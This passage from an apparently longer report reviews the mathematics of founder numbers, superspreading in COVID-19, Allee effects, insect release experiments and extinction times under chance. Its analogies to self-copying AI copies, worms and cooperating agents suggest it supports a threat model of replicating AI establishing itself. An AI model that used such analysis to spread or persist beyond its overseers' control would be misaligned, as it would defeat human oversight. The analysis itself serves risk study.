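Lloyd-Smith and colleagues concluded that this variation makes extinction more likely and outbreaks rarer but more explosive than models based on averages predict. Outbreaks are more explosive because fewer surviving lines make up the same overall mean. With an R0 of 2, the mean number of copies in the fifth generation is 32 whatever *k* is. If offspring are Poisson-distributed, about 80 per cent of lines are still alive by then, and they average 40 copies each. If *k* is 0.1, only about 12 per cent are still alive, so they must average about 270. A typical surviving line lasted that long because one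 of its first few members produced a very large number of copies.

The burst fades once a line has many copies, and its growth then averages out to a doubling each generation, as in any other line with an R0 of 2. But someone who saw only the survivors' first generations would probably overestimate R0.

The SARS estimate has held up well. Wang and colleagues (2021) collected 60 estimates of *k* from 26 studies in *Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19*. The SARS estimates all lay between 0.12 and 0.20. Those for MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, ranged from 0.06 to 2.94, or from extreme superspreading to nearly Poisson transmission. Nine in ten of all the estimates were below 1.

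### How uneven was SARS-CoV-2?

By late February 2020 some countries had found many imported cases of COVID-19 and few local ones, while others had large outbreaks. Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, used this contrast to estimate *k*. They took the numbers of imported and local cases in each affected country from a World Health Organization report and found the values of *k* for which a branching process would produce outbreaks of those sizes. They estimated *k* at 0.1, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.2, assuming an R0 of 2.5. On that estimate, about 10 per cent of infected people caused 80 per cent of infections.

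With a *k* of 0.1 and an R0 of 2.5, the extinction probability is 0.86, and it falls from 0.93 to 0.76 as *k* increases across its plausible range. The estimate of *k* was itself derived from how often imported cases had led to little or no local spread, so these figures are not independent evidence that introductions often fail.

Contact tracing is another way to estimate *k*, since investigators can count the people each case infected. It has mostly given higher values. *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* (Wegehaupt, Endo and Vassall, 2023) reviewed 28 studies, most of which used contact tracing, national surveillance data or both. The estimates of *k* ranged from 0.04 to 2.97, with a median of 0.31, and were below 1 in all but two studies. Pooling the estimates reported in enough detail gave 0.41 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.60).

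*Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2* (McKee, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combined individual case data on 9,591 people from 259 studies, nearly all of them infected in 2020. Two-thirds infected nobody, 17 per cent infected one person and 3 per cent infected more than five. The two people who infected the most others were a fitness instructor in Hong Kong, who infected 101, and a lecturer in the Chinese city of Tonghua, who infected 81. The fitted *k* was 0.27.

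With an R0 of 2.5, the estimate by McKee and colleagues gives an extinction probability of about 0.70, and the pooled estimate by Wegehaupt and colleagues gives about 0.60. Bringing the risk of extinction below 1 per cent takes 10 founders with the pooled estimate and 31 with a *k* of 0.1, so the disagreement between estimates matters for any forecast about a few infected travellers.

Part of the disagreement comes from how investigators treat people who seem to have infected nobody. If nobody traced a person's contacts, recording a zero makes transmission look more uneven than it was. For the Indian state of Karnataka, Gupta and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.04 from all 6,824 cases but at 0.12 from the 956 whose contacts had definitely been traced (figures from the review by Wegehaupt and colleagues). Leaving out the last case in each chain makes transmission look more even than it was,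 because many of those people really did infect nobody. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* includes a comparison in which leaving them out raised the estimates of *k* about tenfold. MERS, Ebola and influenza then no longer looked overdispersed, and even SARS had a median *k* of 0.87.

The value of *k* also depends on where people meet. Sun and colleagues, in another study that Wegehaupt and colleagues review, estimated a *k* of 0.72 for transmission within households in the Chinese province of Hunan, 0.19 for other social contacts and 0.14 for contacts in the wider community. Someone can infect only a few people at home but could infect many more in a crowded room. A single *k* for a virus therefore averages over the places where infected people happened to be, often while restrictions were in force. The mean in the data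 that McKee and colleagues assembled was 0.88 infections per case, which is too low for a virus spreading freely. The reviews consistently found that SARS-CoV-2 transmission was very uneven, but they did not establish a value of *k* that would apply in a new place.

### Counting introductions that failed

A direct test would follow many introductions from the day of arrival and count how many died out. Nobody did this for SARS-CoV-2, and the two best-known studies each provide only part of such a test.

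*Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* (Pekar, Worobey and colleagues, 2021) estimated how long the virus had been spreading in people before its discovery, partly by simulating epidemics that began with one infected person. The simulated population was a network in which most people had few contacts and a few had very many, with an average of 16. The infection and recovery rates came from Wuhan in January 2020, before the city's lockdown.

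In these simulations 70.3 per cent of the epidemics died out. Those that did typically never spread beyond the first case, and none exceeded 44 infections. Half of these were over by the eighth day. The proportion that died out rose to 80.5 per cent with slower transmission and fell to 53.6 per cent with faster transmission. When Pekar and colleagues halved the number of contacts to represent a rural community, 94.5 per cent died out. When they cut contacts by three-quarters, 99.6 per cent did.

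One result seems to contradict the mathematics above. On random networks with the same average number of contacts but no superspreading, epidemics died out more often, 83.7 per cent of the time. Pekar and colleagues conclude that the uneven transmission of SARS-CoV-2 favours its persistence. This is probably because their comparison held the average number of contacts fixed but let R0 change. Suppose that half the people in a network have 2 contacts and half have 30. The average is 16, but an infection that travels along contacts reaches the well-connected people far more often, so the people it reaches have about 28 contacts on average. An uneven network therefore raises R0 as well as the variance. Here the higher R0 evidently outweighed the variance, which does not contradict Lloyd-Smith and colleagues' result because they compare replicators with equal R0.

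The figure of 70.3 per cent comes from the chosen rates and network, without using any observed failures. It is close to the 70 per cent that follows from the *k* of McKee and colleagues, which is mildly reassuring, although that calculation assumed an R0 of 2.5. Pekar and colleagues also suggest that viruses like SARS-CoV-2 may often spill over into people, even if pandemics are rare. Their main simulation supports this only weakly. If 70.3 per cent of introductions fail, an average of 2.4 failures precede each success, and nearly a third of the time there are none. The rural simulations support it more strongly, since a failure rate of 99.6 per cent means about 250 failures for every success.

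Pekar and colleagues mention cases in France and California in December 2019 and January 2020 that did not lead to sustained transmission. A few such cases show that introductions can fail, but estimating how often they fail requires a count of all the introductions in the same period.

Researchers can count introductions on a much larger scale by sequencing genomes, because viruses that descend from the same arrival share mutations. In *Establishment and lineage dynamics of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in the UK*, du Plessis, McCrone and colleagues (2021) analysed 50,887 genomes collected up to late June 2020, 26,181 of them from the UK. They defined a UK transmission lineage as two or more UK genomes descended from an ancestor outside the country, and found 1,179 such lineages. Another 1,650 UK genomes belonged to no lineage. Of the lineages, 72.4 per cent contained fewer than ten genomes, while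 the eight largest together contained more than a quarter of all the UK genomes.

Most of those small lineages were probably not introductions that died out early. By early May, sequencing had covered only about 0.66 per cent of UK infections, or one in 150, so ten genomes represent roughly 1,500 infections. An introduction that ended after three infections had less than one chance in 7,000 of yielding the two genomes needed to count as a lineage. The 1,650 single genomes are also an unreliable count of failed introductions, because du Plessis and colleagues expect that many of them would have joined a lineage if more infections had been sequenced.

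The differences in size between the lineages also can't be attributed to chance alone, because earlier arrivals had longer to grow. The eight largest lineages were all first detected before the government announced a national lockdown on 23 March. By 1 June, more than 73 per cent of the lineages had not been detected for over four weeks, and the small ones disappeared soonest. This is expected when restrictions push the average number of infections per case below one, because every lineage then eventually dies out and small ones do so quickly. Du Plessis and colleagues think superspreading probably strengthened the pattern, since it makes a small lineage more likely to die out early.

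The UK genomes show that the virus took hold there more than a thousand separate times, which du Plessis and colleagues consider an underestimate, but not how many introductions it took. If 70 per cent of single introductions failed, 1,179 successes would imply about 4,000 arrivals, and if 86 per cent failed, about 8,400. Du Plessis and colleagues also used travel volumes and infections abroad to estimate how the intensity of importation rose and fell. They used this estimate to date the lineages they had detected, and did not count the infected travellers who passed the virus to nobody.

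## Minimum founding numbers and Allee effects

Biologists who release insects to control a weed know how many they released and can check later whether any descendants remain. Their records therefore include a count of failed introductions, which the coronavirus genomes lacked. Biologists can also use the releases to test an assumption behind the formula *q*ⁿ, that a founder's chance of leaving surviving descendants doesn't depend on how many others arrive with it. This assumption is false for some species, because individuals in small groups survive or reproduce less well.

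### Why small groups can do worse

*Inverse density dependence and the Allee effect* describes an Allee effect as a positive relationship between density and growth in populations at low numbers. The effect is named after the zoologist W. C. Allee, who wrote about how animals benefit from one another's company. A weak Allee effect slows the growth of a small population without reversing it. A strong one makes growth negative below a certain size, called the Allee threshold. Suppose each AI copy makes two others on average when copies are plentiful. A weak effect might cut that to 1.2 among the first few copies, and a strong one to 0.7.

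A frequent cause of Allee effects is difficulty finding a mate, and plants can have the same trouble. *Limited evidence for the demographic Allee effect from numerous species across taxa* (Gregory, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) cites an experiment on a cordgrass invading an estuary. Scattered plants at the edge of the invasion received too little pollen compared with plants in established clumps.

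Larger numbers can also protect a population from predators. On the Channel Islands of California, adult foxes survived a rise in predation better when there were more foxes to share the risk. Insects that lay many eggs may together produce more larvae than the local spiders can eat, but a few founders cannot. Animals that hunt together, such as African wild dogs, may catch less when the pack is small. Some bark beetles can colonise a healthy conifer only by attacking in large numbers, because the tree's resin kills the first arrivals. The agents that pool their work in Crawley and Tanaka's theory would also have an Allee effect, as would a program that needed several machines to run one copy.

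A disadvantage of small numbers does not always slow the population's growth. In small fox populations, competition was weaker, so litters were larger and more of the young survived. This offset enough of the extra deaths to keep growth positive, so the Allee effect was weak. Ecologists therefore distinguish a component Allee effect, which harms one part of life such as mating or survival, from a demographic Allee effect, which lowers the growth rate of the whole population. Only a demographic effect changes the chance of establishment. It isn't safe to assume that an animal has one just because it lives in groups, since robust evidence that social species are more prone to Allee effects remains rare (Angulo, Luque and colleagues, 2018, *Allee effects in social species*).

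### A growth equation with a threshold

Gregory and colleagues use an equation for the per-copy growth rate *r*, the natural logarithm of the ratio between one year's count and the last:

$$r = r_m\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)\left(1-\frac{A}{N}\right)$$

Here *N* is the size of the population, *r*ₘ sets how fast it can grow, *K* is the capacity (the number the environment can support) and *A* is the Allee threshold. The first bracket falls to zero as *N* approaches *K*. The second is negative when *N* is below *A*, zero when *N* equals *A*, and close to 1 when *N* is much larger than *A*. Setting *A* to zero removes the Allee effect and leaves ordinary logistic growth, in which the smallest populations grow fastest per head.

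With *r*ₘ = 0.5, *A* = 20 and *K* = 1,000, a population of 40 grows by 27 per cent in a year. The annual growth rate peaks at about 45 per cent when the population is about 141, the square root of *AK*, and falls to zero at 1,000. A population of 10 shrinks to 6 after one year, 2 after two years and practically none after three. The proportional decline speeds up because each loss further lowers the growth rate per individual.

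### How chance blurs the threshold

In this equation, if the threshold is 20, a population of 19 animals dies out and one of 21 survives. Real populations gain and lose members at random, so either one may cross the threshold. In *Allee effects in stochastic populations* (2002), Dennis returned to a problem he had first treated in 1989 and worked out what happens to the threshold when chance is included.

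Let *P*(*n*) be the probability that a population of *n* reaches some large, safe size before it dies out. Over a short time the population changes by a random amount, and *m*(*n*) and *v*(*n*) are the mean and variance of that change per unit of time. The probability of success now must equal the average of the probabilities a moment later. Expanding that average for small changes gives

$$m(n)\,P'(n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(n)\,P''(n) = 0.$$

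The slope *P*′ is positive, because extra copies improve the chance of success, and the variance *v* is also positive, so the curvature *P*″ must have the opposite sign to *m*. Below the Allee threshold *A*, the population shrinks on average, so *m* is negative and the curve of success against founder number bends upward. Above *A*, *m* is positive and the curve bends downward. The curve is therefore S-shaped, with its inflection point exactly at *A*, however large the random variation is. Without a threshold, *m* is positive from the first founder and the curve bends downward throughout, as 1 − *q*ⁿ does.

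The table compares the two curves for the constant rates used earlier, 0.3 copyings and 0.2 removals per copy per day. In the last column, those rates apply only above ten copies. Below ten the two rates are swapped, and at exactly ten they are equal.

| Founders | Chance of establishment, independent founders | Chance of establishment, threshold at ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 56% | 1% |
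| 5 | 87% | 6% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% |
| 15 | 99.8% | 93% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99% |

With the threshold, five founders still succeed about once in 17 attempts, and 15 founders fail about once in 15. The threshold also changes how much each extra founder helps. If founders are independent, the first raises the chance of success by 33 percentage points and the tenth by less than one. With the threshold, the first raises it by less than half a point and the tenth by 17 points.

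With the threshold, it also matters whether the founders arrive together. Ten independent founders have a 98 per cent chance of establishing a population whether they arrive on one day or singly over ten years. Under the threshold, ten that arrive together have an even chance, but ten that arrive one at a time, each after the previous founder's line has died out, have a combined chance of only about 4 per cent.

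A population that reaches the threshold can still go extinct. *Pushed beyond the brink* (2014) describes a widespread belief among ecologists that populations with a strong Allee effect are especially vulnerable to changing conditions, because a run of bad years can carry them back below the threshold. Ecologists have used fluctuating numbers combined with a strong Allee effect to explain the extinction of the once extremely abundant passenger pigeon.

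### Telling the two curves apart

Both curves rise with founder number, so a finding that larger releases succeed more often fits either. The shape is more informative, but it depends on the axis. If each founder independently has a 3 per cent chance of starting a lasting line, ten founders succeed 26 per cent of the time and a hundred succeed 95 per cent. Ecologists often plot founder numbers on a logarithmic scale, with equal spacing between 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and on that scale these chances form an S-shape even without an Allee effect. Logistic regression, the usual statistical method for data on success and failure, fits an S-shaped curve whatever the cause.

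A better test compares failure rates for groups of different sizes. Independent founders all fail with probability *q*ⁿ, so doubling their number squares the failure rate. If groups of ten fail 70 per cent of the time, groups of twenty should fail 49 per cent of the time. A much lower rate for twenty would mean that the founders had helped one another. Differences between sites, however, make the failure rate fall more slowly as groups get larger, which could hide an Allee effect. If half the sites are hopeless and half are good, twenty founders will fail at the hopeless ones as surely as ten.

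Growth per founder is another way to test for an Allee effect. If founders are independent and food is plentiful, the average number of offspring per founder does not depend on the number of founders. With an Allee effect, it rises with the number of founders, then falls once the population becomes crowded. The average must include populations that died out, because leaving them out would overstate the growth of small releases.

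### Releases of beetles and psyllids

In *Experimental Invasions Using Biological Control Introductions*, Grevstad (1999) released two species of leaf beetle to feed on purple loosestrife, an invasive wetland plant, at 36 sites in central New York State. Each release had 20, 60, 180 or 540 beetles, and Grevstad counted the populations over the next three years. For both species, larger releases were more likely to establish and had higher growth rates.

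Grevstad also released 20 egg-carrying females, each on her own. One of them founded a population that was still there three generations later, when the study ended. If each female had a 1 in 20 chance of success, independently of the others, and half the beetles in the larger releases were such females, then 20 beetles would establish a population about 40 per cent of the time, 60 beetles about 79 per cent and 180 beetles about 99 per cent. Chance alone could therefore make larger releases much more successful, and the evidence for an Allee effect comes from the growth rates. This calculation is rough, because with one success in 20 the true chance could be well below 1 per cent or as high as 25 per cent. The females had already mated, so the trial could not detect any difficulty in finding a mate.

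In New Zealand, Memmott, Craze and colleagues (2005) released a psyllid, a small sap-sucking insect that attacks the weed broom, at 55 sites along a 135-kilometre line. They made ten releases each of 2, 4, 10, 30 and 90 insects, and five of 270. Six years later, psyllids were present at 22 of the sites. Larger releases were more likely to establish, but release size mattered only during the first year, when chance extinction and Allee effects should both be strongest. Some of the releases of two and four insects succeeded, which would be very unlikely if the psyllid had a high Allee threshold.

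Williams, Brockerhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Probing the role of propagule pressure, stochasticity, and Allee effects*, compare the psyllid experiment with Grevstad's and report that it gave no evidence of an Allee effect. They add that about 30 per cent of the psyllid sites were lost because the site itself was destroyed. These losses made up roughly half of all the failures, and a larger release would have prevented few of them.

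Williams and colleagues ran their own experiment in New Zealand with another leaf beetle, which feeds on the weed tradescantia. They released 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 unmated adults onto patches of potted plants, with five sites for each number. After 19 weeks, 11 of the 30 sites had no pupae, and all 11 had received 16 beetles or fewer. Population growth per beetle first rose with release size and then levelled off or fell, as an Allee effect predicts.

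The evidence for that pattern is modest. The fitted curve explained 17 per cent of the variation in growth and did only slightly better than a straight line. Williams and colleagues measured growth as a logarithm, and because the logarithm of zero is undefined, they added 0.001 to include extinct populations, which then count as having extremely negative growth. Small releases die out more often by chance alone, so this measure can rise with release size even if beetles do not help one another. Leaving out four sites where the beetles vanished within the first four weeks reduced the problem, but seven of the 26 populations in the analysis were still extinct ones. Williams and colleagues conclude that chance and an Allee effect both contributed, and that they could not fully separate the two. The experiment also ended before winter, so its successful populations had lasted only one season.

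### Ten to a hundred founders

*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies of founder number and establishment in plants, invertebrates and vertebrates. Larger introductions were more likely to succeed, with an average correlation of about 0.44. The effect was weaker in plants, perhaps because many can reproduce without a partner. Individual studies found effects ranging from strongly positive to zero, and a few found negative effects.

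In the eleven studies that were experiments with usable data on each release, ten times as many founders multiplied the odds of establishment (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 11. If ten founders succeed a quarter of the time, a hundred would succeed nearly four times in five. Most of the change came between 10 and 100 founders, and success was never certain even at the upper end.

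Independent founders with a 3 per cent chance each of establishing a population would produce a critical range of 10 to 100, so that range alone does not show a threshold. In that example, the odds of establishment rise more than fiftyfold between 10 and 100 founders. The observed increase was much gentler, which suggests that the releases in an experiment did not all face the same conditions. Averaging over good and bad sites flattens the curve and could also hide a threshold, so the pooled data do not favour either a threshold or independent founders.

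Cassey and colleagues also compared studies that counted individuals with studies that counted separate releases. If strong Allee effects were common, putting many individuals into one release should matter more than making many small releases. They found no evidence of a difference, but only 14 of the 70 results in that comparison concerned the number of releases.

### The spongy moth

The spongy moth, formerly called the gypsy moth, is a European insect whose caterpillars strip leaves from trees in eastern North America. Females of the invading strain do not fly and attract males by scent, so many may never mate where moths are scarce. A 2006 study by Johnson and colleagues, which Gregory and colleagues describe as rigorous, found a demographic Allee effect at the leading edge of the invasion.

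Johnson and colleagues noticed that the moth's range expanded in regular pulses, separated by periods when it hardly moved. They attributed the pulses to a strong Allee effect combined with occasional long-distance travel. A few moths from dense populations behind the front start new colonies, but colonies that stay below the threshold die out. The front advances when populations near it peak and enough moths disperse at once to start colonies above the threshold. Suppressing those peaks could therefore slow the invasion considerably, even if many moths remained elsewhere.

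### How common are Allee effects?

According to *Allee effects and resilience in stochastic populations*, ecologists view Allee effects as "widespread if not common". Gregory and colleagues tested that view on counts of 1,198 animal and plant populations, each of a different species. They fitted five models to each series: random fluctuation with no trend in growth, exponential growth, logistic growth, and versions of the last two with an Allee threshold. They compared the models using a statistical score that rewarded a close fit and penalised extra complexity. The models with a threshold received 12 per cent of the total support and were best for only 13 populations, or 1.1 per cent.

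Some of this shortfall probably comes from the method. Other researchers had already found a demographic Allee effect in some of the species in the data, such as the spongy moth and the Atlantic cod, but a threshold model did not rank first for either. Measurement error can also hide the effect or imitate it. When Gregory and colleagues added random errors to the counts, a different model ranked first for the 13 populations about half the time, although the total support for threshold models rose. Bradshaw argues in *The elusive Allee effect* that such tests are biased towards finding that growth slows as numbers rise, and that the 13 cases are therefore probably a vast underestimate.

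Another possible explanation is that few of the populations were ever small enough to reveal a threshold. Gregory and colleagues checked and found no sign that threshold models had more support in populations with very low counts. Their check is not conclusive, because "low" was relative to each population's own maximum. In the 1,185 series for which a threshold model was not the best, the lowest count was typically about 13 per cent of the highest. In the example with a threshold of 20 and a capacity of 1,000, a population of 130 is growing at nearly its fastest rate, and its counts would not reveal the threshold. Populations that fall below such a threshold tend to vanish quickly and leave few counts.

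Kramer, Dennis and colleagues reviewed 91 studies designed to look for Allee effects (*The Evidence for Allee Effects*, 2009). They found conclusive evidence in 59 animal species, but little evidence in most populations of a critical density below which the population is likely to fail. Neither *q*ⁿ nor the S-shaped curve is therefore a safe default for a newly arrived species that nobody has studied.

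### Doubts about the bird records

Much of the evidence that founder number matters comes from the records of acclimatisation societies, which released foreign birds and mammals in New Zealand. Critics have argued that the apparent effect depends on several analyses of the same records, and that it is unusually strong in New Zealand, a pattern some call the "Kiwi" effect. Historical records are also hard to interpret because people chose how many animals to release. If they released more birds of the species they expected to do well, larger releases would have succeeded more often even if numbers made no difference.

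Cassey and colleagues replied by treating the eight studies based on the New Zealand records as a single group, so that repeated use of the same data did not inflate the result. Across all the studies, the effect of founder number was still clearly positive, averaging 0.47 on their scale. The effect for New Zealand alone was larger, at 0.74, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped only narrowly. New Zealand may therefore still be somewhat unusual, but the overall effect does not depend on the New Zealand data.

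The experiments are stronger evidence because researchers set the number of founders themselves. Williams and colleagues assigned release sizes to sites at random, so their larger releases could not have succeeded merely because the researchers had put more beetles at sites that looked promising.

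## Independent bad luck, shared bad conditions and the time to extinction

An Allee effect links the fates of copies because they help one another, and outside conditions can link them too. A drought may kill beetles across a whole site, and a software patch may close the same hole on every machine a worm could reach. Ecologists call chance changes that affect all copies at once environmental stochasticity. Demographic stochasticity is chance in the births and deaths of individual copies, independent from one copy to the next. The formula *q*ⁿ accounts only for demographic stochasticity.

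### Which kind of chance averages out

At the constant rates used earlier, 0.3 copyings and 0.2 removals per copy per day, the population grows on average by 0.1 per copy per day. Each copy adds 0.5, the sum of the two rates, to the variance of the daily change. The population's growth rate is an average over its *N* copies, so if their luck is independent, its variance is 0.5/*N*. With 5 copies the growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.32, about three times its mean. With 100 copies the standard deviation is 0.07, and with 10,000 it is 0.007.

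Shared conditions affect every copy at once, so their effects don't average out in a larger population. If the weather typically moves every copy's growth rate up or down by 0.1 a day, it changes a population of 10,000 by about 1,000 a day, while independent births and deaths change it by about 70. At these rates, the two effects are equal in a population of 50. Melbourne's encyclopedia chapter *Demographic stochasticity* reports that ecologists can often ignore the randomness of individual births and deaths above about 100 individuals, although that threshold varies by several orders of magnitude between populations.

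A small introduction is not spared from shared conditions, because they change the odds that every founder faces.

### Growth on average with certain extinction

Suppose each generation is equally likely to be good or bad, and all living copies face the same conditions. The mean number of offspring, *R*, is 3 in a good generation and 0.3 in a bad one. The arithmetic mean of *R* is 1.65, so the expected population grows by 65 per cent each generation and is about 150 times its starting size after ten.

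Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, however, so a good generation followed by a bad one multiplies the population by 3 × 0.3, or 0.9. The geometric mean of *R* is the square root of 0.9, about 0.95. Ten generations split evenly between good and bad leave 59 per cent of the original population. The population grows over ten generations only if at least six are good, which happens 38 per cent of the time. Nine or ten good generations occur only about once in 93 times, but these cases account for 77 per cent of the expected 150-fold increase.

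Over a long period the share of good generations approaches one half, but this population needs slightly more than 52 per cent to avoid shrinking. It is therefore certain to go extinct, however many copies it starts with.

Smith and Wilkinson (1969), in *On Branching Processes in Random Environments*, proved the general rule for conditions that vary independently from one generation to the next. Extinction is certain unless

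$$E[\log R] > 0,$$

that is, unless the average of the logarithm of *R* is positive, which is the same as a geometric mean above 1. In the example the average is (1.099 − 1.204)/2, or −0.053. When it is positive, a line has some chance of lasting for ever, provided that conditions in which practically no copy reproduces are rare enough.

The rule is easy to check for the geometric offspring distribution. If the line of each offspring survives with probability *s*, the generating function given earlier implies that the parent's line survives with probability *Rs*/(1 + *Rs*), and the reciprocal of that is 1 + 1/(*Rs*). Applying this generation after generation gives the survival probability *S* for a particular sequence of conditions:

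$$\frac{1}{S} = 1 + \frac{1}{R_1} + \frac{1}{R_1R_2} + \frac{1}{R_1R_2R_3} + \cdots$$

With a constant *R* of 2, the sum is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⋯ = 2, so *S* is one half, as before. When *R* is 3 in good generations and 0.3 in bad ones, the products in the denominators eventually shrink towards zero, the terms grow without limit, and *S* is zero. If *R* were 0.6 in bad generations, the geometric mean would be 1.34 and the sum would be finite, so *S* would be above zero.

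Even then, *qⁿ* would overstate the protection that several founders give. With geometric offspring, a founder makes no copies with probability 0.25 in a good generation and 0.625 in a bad one. Ten founders who share their first generation all fail to reproduce about 0.45 per cent of the time, which is 18 times as often as ten founders who each draw their own conditions. Smith and Wilkinson's theorem covers this as well: the extinction probability for *n* founders is the average of *Q*ⁿ, where *Q* is the extinction probability of one line under a given sequence of conditions. (Founders may also share hidden conditions that never change, which the next section takes up.)

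Lewontin and Cohen had reached the same criterion in 1969 without modelling individuals. Keiding (1974), in *Extinction and exponential growth in random environments*, pointed out that the two conditions are equivalent and that the branching-process version had not yet influenced ecologists much.

### How long an established population lasts

A population that survives its first generations still dies out eventually if its environment can hold only a limited number of copies. *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (Lande, 1993) compares how long this takes under different kinds of chance. In Lande's model, a population grows at a constant average rate *r* per head until it reaches a ceiling, the carrying capacity *K*, and it is extinct when it falls to one individual. He started each population at *K* because a population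 that avoids early extinction usually climbs there quickly and spends most of its life nearby.

Under demographic stochasticity alone, the mean time to extinction *T* is nearly exponential in capacity:

$$T \propto \frac{e^{aK}}{K}, \qquad a = \frac{2r}{V_1}.$$

*V*₁ is the variance between individuals in their contribution to growth, which was 0.5 in the example above. Under environmental stochasticity alone, *T* is proportional to a power of capacity:

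$$T \propto K^c, \qquad c = \frac{2r}{V_e} - 1.$$

*V*ₑ is the variance of the growth rate that all individuals share. The long-run growth rate is *r* − *V*ₑ/2, and the exponent is twice that rate divided by *V*ₑ. The long-run rate corresponds to Smith and Wilkinson's average of log *R*, so the exponent is positive only if their criterion is met.

The two laws differ because the populations die in different ways. Independent bad luck has to kill nearly every individual, and each additional individual makes that less likely by a constant factor, so the time to extinction grows exponentially with *K*. A bad season removes the same proportion of a population whatever its size, so the number of bad seasons in a row needed to destroy it grows only with the logarithm of *K*. The chance of such a run falls exponentially with its length, so the time to extinction grows as a power of *K*. The exponent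 is larger when the growth rate is high or its variance is low. Some organisms have evolved to reduce this variance even though doing so lowers their average growth.

Catastrophes also produce a power law. Lande modelled catastrophes that strike at random, each removing a fixed proportion of the population, with steady growth in between. The exponent is β/ε, where ε is the size of a catastrophe on the logarithmic scale and β solves β/(e^β − 1) = λε/*r*. Here λ is the rate of catastrophes, and λε/*r* is the share of growth that they cancel. Wilcox and Elderd (2003) object that general results of this kind rely on a simple treatment of catastrophes.

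The table applies Lande's formulas to a population whose growth rate is 0.1 a year, with *V*₁ equal to 1. It shows the effect of each kind of chance on its own. In the last row, catastrophes arrive every 64 years on average, and each leaves 13.5 per cent of the population alive.

| Source of chance | Mean time, capacity 20 | Mean time, capacity 200 | Gain from tenfold capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
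| Independent births and deaths | 140 years | 5 × 10¹⁶ years | 360 trillion times |
| Changing conditions, *V*ₑ = 0.1 (*c* = 1) | 320 years | 3,900 years | 12 times |
| Changing conditions, *V*ₑ = 0.05 (*c* = 3) | 36,000 years | 36 million years | 1,000 times |
| Catastrophes | 480 years | 5,300 years | 11 times |

At a capacity of 20, independent bad luck is the most dangerous of the four, but at 200 it hardly matters and the population's survival depends on its environment.

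Ecologists were more pessimistic before Lande's paper. Shaffer ranked catastrophes as the worst threat, followed by environmental and then demographic stochasticity. Goodman claimed that under environmental stochasticity, a tenfold increase in carrying capacity always lengthens a population's lifetime less than tenfold. Lande showed that this claim assumes *r* is less than *V*ₑ/2, which makes the long-run growth rate negative, and that few species would exist if this were generally true. He found that lifetime grows faster than capacity whenever *r* exceeds *V*ₑ, and that theory alone can't settle whether catastrophes or ordinary environmental fluctuations are worse.

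If the long-run growth rate is negative, raising the capacity *K* adds little to the lifetime, which grows only with the logarithm of *K* under every kind of chance. In the example where *R* is 3 or 0.3, starting with ten times as many copies adds about 44 generations, whether the increase is from one founder to ten or from a hundred thousand to a million.

A mean time to extinction can also mislead, because extinction times vary widely around it. Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010) explain in *Stochastic models of population extinction* that an established population's risk of extinction is roughly constant from year to year. A mean of 3,900 years therefore implies a 2.5 per cent chance of extinction in any given century, including the first. For a population that starts with a few individuals, the mean is a poor guide to the early risk.

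### The flour beetles

To use these formulas, an ecologist has to know how much of the variation in a population's growth is demographic and how much is environmental. Melbourne and Hastings (2008), in *New stochastic Ricker models show that extinction risk could be much higher*, showed that the usual way of dividing this variation could be badly wrong. They started from the Ricker model, a standard equation for populations that grow more slowly when crowded, and built versions with different combinations of four sources of chance: the births and deaths of otherwise identical individuals, changes in the environment, the sex of each individual, and lasting differences between individuals in survival or fertility. All but the environmental source are demographic, because they affect individuals separately.

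Melbourne and Hastings applied the models to laboratory populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium*. When all four sources of variability were included, the demographic ones accounted for most of it. Under the simpler standard models, most of it would have appeared to come from the environment. According to Scientific American's *The Role of Random Events in Extinction*, chance variation in the sex ratio and physical differences such as body size both mattered a good deal. A small group that happens to produce mostly males has few females to lay the next generation's eggs.

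Melbourne and Hastings conclude that ecologists could be underestimating extinction risk by orders of magnitude. The table shows demographic chance as harmless in a population of 200, but Melbourne and Hastings compare the two kinds of chance at the same observed level of variability. Suppose the yearly growth rate of a population of 200 has a variance of 0.05. If the environment causes it, the table gives a lifetime of 36 million years. If individuals cause it, *V*₁ must be 10, since *V*₁/200 is 0.05, and Lande's demographic formula gives about 170 years. The formula is rough at so high a variance, but the gap is enormous. The lifetimes differ because demographic variance grows as the population shrinks. If the population fell to 20, demographic variance would rise to 0.5, while environmental variance would still be 0.05.

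For copies without sexes, such as worms, lasting differences between individuals remain. The uneven reproduction described earlier raises *V*₁ directly.

It is uncertain how far the beetle result extends. Bradshaw (2009), in *Wobbling to extinction*, welcomed it and argued that conservationists should aim for populations of at least several thousand. He also noted that the experiments tightly controlled environmental variation, so demographic chance was likely to dominate in them, and wild populations might show a different balance. The conservation ecologist Sandy Andelman told *Scientific American* that researchers still needed to explore the implications for real species, and she planned with Melbourne to try the model on primates and elephants. The warning about method does carry over. A model that omits a source of demographic variation will attribute that variation to the environment.

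### Rare events and runs of bad years

Lande and his predecessors used a diffusion approximation, which treats population size as continuous and describes its typical fluctuations around carrying capacity. The extinction of a large population is an extreme fluctuation, so their formula extrapolates from typical ones. Ovaskainen and Meerson conclude that the classical results are correct only when the growth rate is small.

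Their review recommends large-deviation methods, in particular one that physicists call WKB after Wentzel, Kramers and Brillouin. It writes the probability of finding the population at size *n* as roughly e^(−*K*·*S*(*n*/*K*)) and solves for the function *S*, which gives the probability of very rare sizes directly, along with the most likely path to extinction. For an infection that people can catch again as soon as they recover, in a community of *N* people, the mean time to extinction grows as

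$$\exp\left[\left(\ln R_0 - 1 + \frac{1}{R_0}\right)N\right].$$

With an R0 of 1.1 and 1,000 people, the diffusion approximation gives the correct exponential term to within 1 per cent. With an R0 of 5 and 100 people, its term is about 7,000 times too small. In the second case, the approximate and exact extinction times are both far too long to matter in practice, so in this model the approximation's error matters least where extinction is a real danger.

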